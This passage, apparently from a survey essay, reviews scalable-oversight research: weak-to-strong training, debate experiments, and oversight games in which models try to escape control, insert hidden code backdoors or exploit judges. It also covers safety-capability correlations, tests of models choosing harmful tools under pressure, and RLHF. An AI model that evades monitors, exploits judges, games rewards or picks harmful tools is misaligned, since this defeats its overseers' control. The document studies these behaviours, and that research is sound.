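| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |

Another language model simulated the users in these 37 cases. It had the full list of requirements, so it only had to recognise a requirement when the system offered it. A real customer may not have thought about refunds or screen readers until somebody asks, and may then choose badly. One real non-expert tried ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding as it builds on the user's answers.

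They then trained the system that asks the questions. Penalising it only for questions the user didn't care about raised its average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward based on the answer key raised the score to 0.559. The non-expert's feedback alone therefore produced a little over a quarter of the improvement from using both.

### Weak models training stronger ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) uses a small model in place of people. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model may learn to copy the labels, including the mistakes, or it may infer the task from them and use its own knowledge to do the task better than the small model can. This is a small, testable version of the Alignment Research Center's question about the vault, where training might produce a reporter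 that passes on what the AI knows or one that repeats what a human would believe.

Researchers measure the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W* | The weak teacher's accuracy |
| *S* | The strong student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels |
| *C* | The same student's accuracy after training on correct labels (the ceiling) |

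Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72% after learning from it, and the student would have scored 80% with correct labels. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that scores 58% has a PGR of −0.1. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, which in this example still leaves one question in five wrong.

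Burns and colleagues' results varied widely by task. On standard language tasks, the larger students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student. The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. On the language tasks, students recovered close to 80% when the training was changed to reward them for being confident in their own answers, including where those differed from the teacher's. This held even when the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4.

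Later researchers studied when this stops working. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a teacher that has to label unfamiliar material, as people might have to when supervising AI on subjects they don't understand. In its tests on images corrupted in 19 ways, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that its method improved alignment more when the teacher and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved much more with a teacher of the same size than with one that had 1.5 billion.

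People may be able to label easy cases correctly but not hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) is therefore relevant to the same problem, although it uses correct labels throughout. Models trained on questions of one difficulty improved most on questions of similar difficulty, and less as the difference in difficulty grew.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of them spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of at best 0.23. A team of AI agents then found methods that reached 0.97. One of the agents' better methods scored 0.78 on the small models, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a percentage point, which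 could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the larger model knew. If so, the method may still work at that size, but its score on the small models didn't predict this result.

### Debates before human and AI judges

The theory of debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test this, experimenters give two models opposite answers to defend and check whether a weaker judge picks the right answer.

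In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but the reverse was true in consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

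Kenton and colleagues tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same material and the debaters' only advantage was being better models, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This matters because a future supervisor may see all the evidence and still not understand it.

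Consultancy is also easy to beat. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it gets half the questions wrong. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate still helped when the stronger model was wrong, much as the two-sided arguments helped participants in Recchia's first study.

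*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge who always believes the AI will be very accurate if the AI is usually truthful, even though such a judge provides no oversight. In the paper's sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have beaten most methods on accuracy.

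One proposed measure is how much an AI gains by telling the truth. Suppose a judge gives the true answer an 80% probability when an AI argues for it, and gives the false answer 60% when the AI argues for that instead. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI gives it the same reward either way, so the score is zero. In a small trial with 100 school maths problems and debaters that had a calculator, debate gave truthful models the largest advantage of any method tested. Consultancy gave them a smaller advantage than having the judge answer alone.

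*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what judges believed before the debate, which the first experiments didn't record. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and wrote pairs of true and false claims about each. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose a claim, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no document that was hidden from the judges.

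| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. For most of the AI judges and settings that Carro and colleagues tried, debate brought no comparable gain. This is a problem for developers who hope to use AI judges, since people alone can't read enough debates to train a large model.

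Using several human judges and weighting their votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges did not improve accuracy significantly, regardless of how many judges they had. When similar judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. This tests the theory more directly, because training gives the debaters a reason to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues summarise two such studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary AI feedback, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters against a weaker judge made them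 more accurate at maths, but also taught them to exploit the judge.

Two other 2026 papers change what the judge has to do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a critic's argument to help a weak judge decide how much to reward a proposed answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has models cooperate instead of compete, reducing a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

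### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how an oversight method's success changes as the supervisor and the AI both improve, whereas a single experiment tests the method with only one supervisor and one AI. The paper describes oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to evade it, with language models playing both parts.

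Each model receives two Elo scores, one for its play as a Guard and one for its play as a Houdini. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it converts the difference between two players' scores into a probability of winning. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

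Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general Elo, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They expected every game to follow the same pattern. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play, so small gains in ability don't raise its game score. Above that level, its game score rises steadily with its general Elo until it plays perfectly. They saw roughly this pattern in a simple counting game, then tested four games that resemble oversight.

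| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade the judge of an assigned answer | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among villagers and eliminate them | Work out who is hiding | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Add a hidden flaw to a working program | Notice it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a company, in a role-play | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

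The percentages are estimates for a whole chain of supervision. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that oversees the next, and so on until the chain covers the 400 points. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Using more steps makes each one easier but adds more chances of failure.

In a simplified example with invented scores, a game favours the Guard enough that it wins half the time against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability. Overseeing that Houdini directly works 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points stronger and wins about 76% of the time, so both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. With three intermediate models, each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52%. If the game gave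 the Guard no advantage, oversight would succeed 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

Debate's success rate is five times that of Wargames, but the two aren't directly comparable because a judge who guesses wins half the debates, whereas a Guard that plays at random almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, the judge's estimated success rate is barely above chance. As the gap widens further, success in debate approaches 50% and success in the other games generally keeps falling.

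The estimates also come from lines fitted to single games. Engels and colleagues did not run the chains. They assumed that the lines continue without levelling off and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. In a real chain, a compromised model might help the next one evade its supervisor.

The slope of each line may be more informative than the percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, because stronger models were more likely to write a flawed program that still passed its tests. Among the flawed programs that passed, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard.

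Recchia and colleagues doubt the encouraging result for debate. Engels and colleagues kept the questions equally difficult while making the judges more capable, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. In practice, people will use more capable AI for harder problems. A fair test would make the questions harder at the same rate.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if developers have to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues point out that if any single failure would be permanent, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of seven successes in a row would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%.

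### Whether the results carry over to larger gaps

All of these experiments depend on an answer key, so they use tasks that somebody can already do or check. Burns and colleagues recognised that this could make their results too optimistic. Large models learn from human-written text, which contains many examples of people doing the same language tasks, so the student may have needed only a hint about which familiar task to do. A model that plans something no human has planned may have no such examples. Burns and colleagues also worried that future models would predict human mistakes very well, and so would more easily learn to copy a human supervisor's errors.

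Experimenters can reply that a task can have a known answer and still be far beyond the supervisor. Surgery questions are hard for freelancers, although surgeons can answer them. Researchers also need an answer key to count the supervisor's errors. These reasons justify using such tasks, but they don't show that the results will hold for tasks nobody can check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues admit that a method may do well in their tests only because the truth is available in the subject they chose.

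The models in these experiments also weren't trying to mislead anyone on their own initiative. In Recchia's studies, people caught some of the model's errors because it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a competent deceiver or a consistently wrong model. In the debates and oversight games, researchers told the models to argue for false answers or to escape. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train the models to behave this way over time, but the companies that own many of them don't allow it. They also note that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would defeat the purpose of having an opponent.

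Testing a supervisor against a model told to deceive her is still better than testing her only against an honest one. If she loses to that model, she has little reason to expect to do better against one that has learned to deceive. If she succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have played its part poorly. Wells's debaters learned to exploit their judge during training, which shows how an oversight method can weaken once a model has an incentive to exploit it.

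Nate Soares raised a deeper objection in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), arguing that once an AI's abilities begin to generalise well, they will generalise further than its alignment does. When a system holds a false belief about physics, its plans fail, which pushes it towards the truth whatever its goals are. But nothing similar corrects a system whose goals differ slightly from the ones its developers intended, because it can pursue the wrong goals successfully. Soares compared this to human evolution, where the skills that took people to the Moon didn't make them care more about reproductive success. He expected AI to make a similar jump in ability, after which alignment methods that had worked before would stop working.

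Quintin Pope disputed the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped people's brains and drives but had no direct control over what they learned during their lives. Human abilities then grew quickly because culture let each generation pass on what it had learned. AI developers train a model's behaviour directly, and models already learn from what people have written, so Pope saw no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

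Beren Millidge went further in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), arguing that recognising a good outcome is usually easier than bringing one about, and that a model learns a great deal about human values from ordinary text. If so, a model's understanding of what people want should stay ahead of its ability to act on it.

The experiments give each side some support. On language tasks, Burns's student models often did the intended task better than their teachers, as Millidge would expect. They did much worse at predicting which replies people prefer, which is closer to alignment than most of the other tasks. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues as evidence that judging isn't always easier than doing. In that study, language models often failed to show that a program was subtly wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

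None of these results tests Soares's central claim. A student that gave the right answer showed that it could tell what people intended, but it had no competing goal. Millidge's argument has the same limitation, since a system can understand human values without adopting them. To test the claim, researchers would need to take a model with a goal of its own and check whether training by a weaker supervisor changes that goal or only teaches the model to hide it.

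How useful the trends are also depends on the disputed question of whether ability jumps suddenly. If it grows gradually, as Shah and colleagues assume, developers should see a method's results getting worse in time to stop relying on it. If it jumps, as Soares expects, the last measurements before the jump could still look good.

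## Measurements of how alignment and capability move together

Researchers who take capability as given assume they can improve an AI's alignment without changing its capability. Since 2022, several groups have looked for evidence of this, mostly by comparing many models' scores on safety and capability tests. Safety is broader than alignment because it also includes qualities such as resistance to misuse.

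### The balance between safety and capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety research should produce differential progress, meaning that it should improve the balance between safety and general capability. They also offer a more cautious standard, under which a method should add almost no general capability.

In an example with invented numbers, the expected safety score across existing models is 40 plus half the capability score. One team trains a model on much more text, and another trains the same model to admit when it doesn't know something.

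| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety expected from the trend | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| More text | 76 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Admitting ignorance | 61 | 78 | 70.5 | 7.5 |

The extra text raised the safety score by ten points, and the other method raised it by eight. But any equally capable model would have had eight of those ten points, so only two count as differential progress. If ordinary models vary by three points on either side of the trend, those two could be due to chance.

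Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a checklist for researchers to fill in about their own papers. It asks them to explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and how it might still hasten capability or a catastrophe. They then tick a box if the work:

- advances tasks that capability researchers already study
- helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning or helpfulness
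- concerns an ability that general intelligence or education strongly predicts in people
- improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them

Each tick is a warning sign, but researchers have a lot of discretion over when to tick a box. In one sample answer, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess their own paper about agents that play text adventure games without behaving immorally. For the experiments, their team had changed a popular software library so that GPT-2 produced text faster. They acknowledge that this helps capability research but leave the box for general goals empty, because the change was minor and other tools gave similar speed-ups. That seems reasonable, but another team could excuse a larger contribution in the same way.

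Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term problems, so they have to advance capability themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on many important problems, and that safety researchers can study the more capable models once others have built them.

### Comparing safety tests with a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely common safety tests follow general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika are among the co-authors, so the paper extends their earlier work and is not an independent check on it.

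The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

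*C*ᵢ = *v*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *v*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *v*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C*ᵢ | The capability score of model *i* |
| *B*ᵢⱼ | Model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j* |
| *v*ⱼ | The weight of test *j*; the squares of the weights add up to 1 |

If there were only two tests, and models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. With all 12 tests, this single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

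Next they oriented every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares two rankings of the same models. When there are no ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

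Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and two American college-entrance tests in mathematics correlate at about 0.82.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Which replies people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Which replies an AI judge prefers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
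| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on questions used in oversight experiments | GPQA, QuALITY | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 0.29, 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
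| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests studied closely followed capability. Repeating the comparison with the amount of computation used in training, instead of the capability score, gave similar results.

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which checks whether a model recognises what is right, but somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which checks how a model behaves when it plays a game. Ren and colleagues think this may be because ETHICS measures knowledge and MACHIAVELLI measures conduct, but they warn against assuming that every test of conduct will be independent of capability.

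How closely a measure tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on what it is meant to measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. Its calibration is worse, but it gets the better score, 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between calibration and accuracy when they used the Brier score, but 0.20 when they measured only the calibration error.

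### What the correlations leave open

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is valid. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero with everything, and Ren and colleagues say their results don't validate the tests with low correlations. Those tests also don't measure a single property that could be called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the *Safetywashing* data and finds that many of the tests with low capability correlations barely correlate with one another, apart from the three kinds of jailbreak.

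Most of the jailbreak results are also hard to distinguish from zero, because with 26 models, two unrelated rankings will by chance have a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty. The strong negative result for weapons knowledge follows from how the test, WMDP, is scored. It asks questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a lower safety score for answering correctly.

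A high correlation between alignment and capability describes only the models that developers have built. A researcher may still be able to improve one property without the other, as Hendrycks and Mazeika found with anomaly detection.

Ren and colleagues go further and suggest that methods for scalable oversight tend to be repackaged capability research. Their evidence is that more capable models answer GPQA and QuALITY questions more accurately. But an oversight experiment uses such questions to compare a judge's accuracy with and without help, often with the models held fixed. A correlation across different models doesn't show whether that help works. Ren and colleagues can fairly reply that researchers often ignore a rule to hold the model constant once a test becomes popular. They prefer tests that can't reward capability at all.

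They also conclude that theoretical arguments about alignment are a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their results do show that such arguments are a poor way to predict which test scores will correlate with capability. But the tests they label "alignment" measure which replies people or AI judges prefer, and a model can write a popular reply whatever it is trying to do. The correlations are therefore little evidence about alignment in Christiano's sense, or about the theorists' claims about systems more capable than their supervisors.

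### Newer models

Some of the original findings hold up on later models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between its own capability score and people's preferences on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) across 69 models. This is close to the earlier 0.62, although the two capability scores are calculated differently. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 79% of the variation across twelve newer benchmarks. It also notes that one underlying capability and several distinct capabilities that improve together over time would explain this pattern equally well.

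*The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.88 between a model's capability and its release date. If developers improve both capability and safety every year, scores on tests of each will rise together even if neither improvement caused the other.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran new tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better at completing retail tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and about the same at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When they widened the comparison to about 40 models, the correlation became −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. Both changes could be due to chance.

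The study shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on who had made them. The developer's identity accounted for a substantial part of the differences that remained after adjusting for capability. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (all of the difference), its effect was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. This supports the strategy better than a low correlation does, because it suggests that something developers choose can change safety without much change in capability. However, the result doesn't identify what the developers did, and tests of knowledge may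 miss differences in the models' ability to act.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' inclinations separately from their capability. They gave a model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The harmful tool was no harder to use, so a model's choice reflected its inclinations more than its skill. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on their measure of how readily models choose the harmful tool. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 16% to 59% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, even though its description and warning stayed the same. The researchers found general capability "largely decoupled" from these inclinations, so a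 more capable model wasn't reliably safer.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People disagree most about reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers developed it partly because designers can't write down everything they want from an AI, and companies then used it to make AI a much more successful product.

In the usual version, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score that predicts those choices. If it gives outputs A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

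*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give 50%, and a score 1.1 higher for A gives 75%. Developers then train the AI to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without writing a formula for a good backflip. By 2022, OpenAI was using RLHF to make language models follow instructions. Its raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT was released later that year and soon had about 100 million users.

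InstructGPT is a good example of alignment in the narrow sense. The small InstructGPT model had no more knowledge than GPT-3 but was much more likely to do what the user asked, which is also why people would pay for it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* treats RLHF as the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika criticise training models on people's preferences about summaries, questions and code. People prefer cleverer answers, so this training partly makes the model more capable. They suggest modelling more lasting values instead, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Other critics point out that RLHF discourages only the bad behaviour that raters can recognise, and that it works equally well for any goal, such as training a spam filter or a program that writes more convincing spam.

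Defenders of RLHF can reply that it made models less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers, and that companies would have looked for some way to make models follow instructions anyway. I think both sides are partly right. RLHF improved the behaviour of existing models, but it also brought in money for larger ones, an effect that correlations between test scores can't measure.

### Alignment taxes, positive and negative

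RLHF can also make a model worse at some things. OpenAI found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and that mixing ordinary text back into training reversed much of the decline. Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not had this kind of further training.

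Other safety methods also have taxes. Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that this lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive, so most developers of image classifiers don't use it. The balance criterion can overrate a method like this. In the invented example, a method that raised safety from 70 to 74 but cut capability from 60 to 50 would be nine points above the trend, the best result of the three, even though developers would probably be least likely to adopt it.

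Some researchers look for a *negative* alignment tax, where the method that makes a system aligned also makes it more capable. They argue that competition will push companies towards more capable AI regardless of objections, so the safest methods to invent are those companies would adopt out of self-interest. Their main example is RLHF. Another is OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before it answers and scored about four times as high as an earlier model on a test of jailbreak resistance. They attribute this to training that rewards each step of the reasoning, but OpenAI's public documentation didn't confirm that it had trained o1 that way.

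Critics reply that the term rests on the wrong comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untuned model completes 40 out of 100 tasks, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests completes 60, and a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful completes 63. The tax is −20 relative to the untuned model but 3 relative to the helpfulness-only model, which is the best unaligned version. A company that cares only about performance would choose the helpfulness-only model, so the second comparison predicts what the company will do.

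A negative tax in the first sense also doesn't mean that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. Alignment work might make today's products more useful on average even if the easiest route to a very powerful system is still an unsafe one. The idea of a negative tax is useful because developers have a selfish reason to adopt some methods. They may be nearly as likely to adopt a method with a small positive tax if customers or regulators insist on safety.

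### Interpretability and a new architecture

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, may also help people design better networks, though many consider it one of the safer kinds of research. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention step compares each piece of text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation in that step. The designers of Hyena, an alternative whose computation grows more slowly, reported using tests from interpretability research to guide their design.

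This shows that the side effect can happen, but one case is little evidence of how common or how large it is. The designers also had other guiding principles and might have reached a similar design without those tests. *Safetywashing* doesn't provide more evidence, because Ren and colleagues left out interpretability for lack of established benchmarks.

### Drawing the line between the two kinds of research

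Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that "alignment" and "capability" describe AI systems much better than they describe research. Important discoveries have effects nobody can foresee. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may consider most existing work useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research improves narrow products, so Ngo counts it as neither alignment nor capability research. If he is right, comparisons of how many people work on each, including those behind the division-of-labour argument, can be very misleading.

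He suggests placing research on a spectrum instead. Research is closer to alignment the more it focuses on a system's worst behaviour rather than its average performance, and the more it tries to understand the system rather than just make it work. He particularly values research on the thinking behind a model's behaviour, because different motives could produce the same behaviour.

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, agrees with much of this but wants a stricter standard, under which research must aim for robust solutions and eventually become mathematically precise. She also treats alignment as a "two-body" problem that involves the AI and its user, so understanding the AI alone is not enough. She puts less weight than Ngo on understanding deep learning, since another approach to AI might be better. She argues that research that falls short of these standards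 is often good enough to advance capability but unlikely to solve alignment.

Another proposal is to define alignment research by the researcher's aim, as work done mainly to make AI aligned. Researchers can easily apply this definition to their own work. Ngo objects that readers would have to learn a scientist's motives before they could classify her paper, and that funders might end up rewarding people for expressing the right opinions.

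The measurements support Ngo's doubts about labelling whole fields. Some tests of ethics correlate strongly with capability and others don't, and the same is true of two formulas for calibration. The 2024 data also give some support to his emphasis on worst cases, since resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with capability. But a test made of difficult cases can still correlate with capability. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy.

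Nobody has tested the other half of Ngo's spectrum in this way, and Hyena is a reason to be careful about it. Kosoy's standards are even harder to check, because a theorem about ideal agents has no benchmark score. Researchers with a method they can run can take the two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which are more informative than either classification. Theorists have no such method, so they still have to judge where their results might lead.

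## The choice between capability and alignment work in universities

Universities can't compete with companies to build the most capable AI, so research that leaves that work to others may suit them. Academics who take capability as given still have to publish, find computing power, get access to models worth studying, and learn skills that will get them their next job. They may also worry that their results will help somebody build a dangerous system sooner.

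### What gets published

The easiest machine-learning paper to publish is a short one whose value reviewers can see at once, such as one that reports a higher score on a test the field already accepts. Most of those tests measure capability. Suppose a student has six months and can either try to raise a model's accuracy on a standard test from 71% to 73% or try to define what it would mean for the conference AI to want frank feedback. Reviewers can compare a higher accuracy with last year's, but they may not see why anyone needed the definition, even if it is a good one. Academics also feel pressure to publish often, and a paper can't start too far from what its readers already accept.

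PabloAMC (2022) argues in *The role of academia in AI Safety* that academic publishing would benefit alignment research because it forces people to find concrete solutions to concrete problems. Simon Skade replied that the same incentives push academics towards work they can do with current systems and subproblems they can finish quickly. Jaime Sevilla suggested that people outside academia should state the problems and academics should solve them. He gave ImageNet as an example to follow, an image-recognition contest that gave computer-vision researchers a common target.

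Steven Byrnes doubted that academics are better at solving well-defined problems. Company researchers had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation, although the problem had been well defined for at least two years. Sevilla answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two of the most important methods for explaining a model's predictions. Byrnes wanted people to decide project by project, and PabloAMC agreed. Byrnes also suspected that a university with a new professorship in AI safety would spend the money on work its professors were doing anyway and describe that work differently in press releases.

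Some researchers have published successful papers by restating an alignment problem instead of improving a score. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good for the person it serves. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the plan being worth 10 or −6 to her. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she knows the plan's true value, she lets it go ahead only in the good case, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*q*, which is better than acting at once only when *q* is below 0.375. A robot already certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting.

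*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* restates a different worry, that an AI might try to gain power whatever its goal is. It proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, the best strategy for most goals is to keep more options open. For example, an agent might be able to reach one outcome by going left, or either of two others by going right. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite is on the right two times out of three.

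Both papers assume a very capable agent and analyze how it would behave, and neither needed much computing power. They show that academics can publish this kind of work, but the success rate is unknown because nobody has counted the restated problems that reviewers rejected.

### How many papers there are

Two groups have used language models to count safety papers at the main AI conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers that three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capability. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a similar method on 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including three on ethics.

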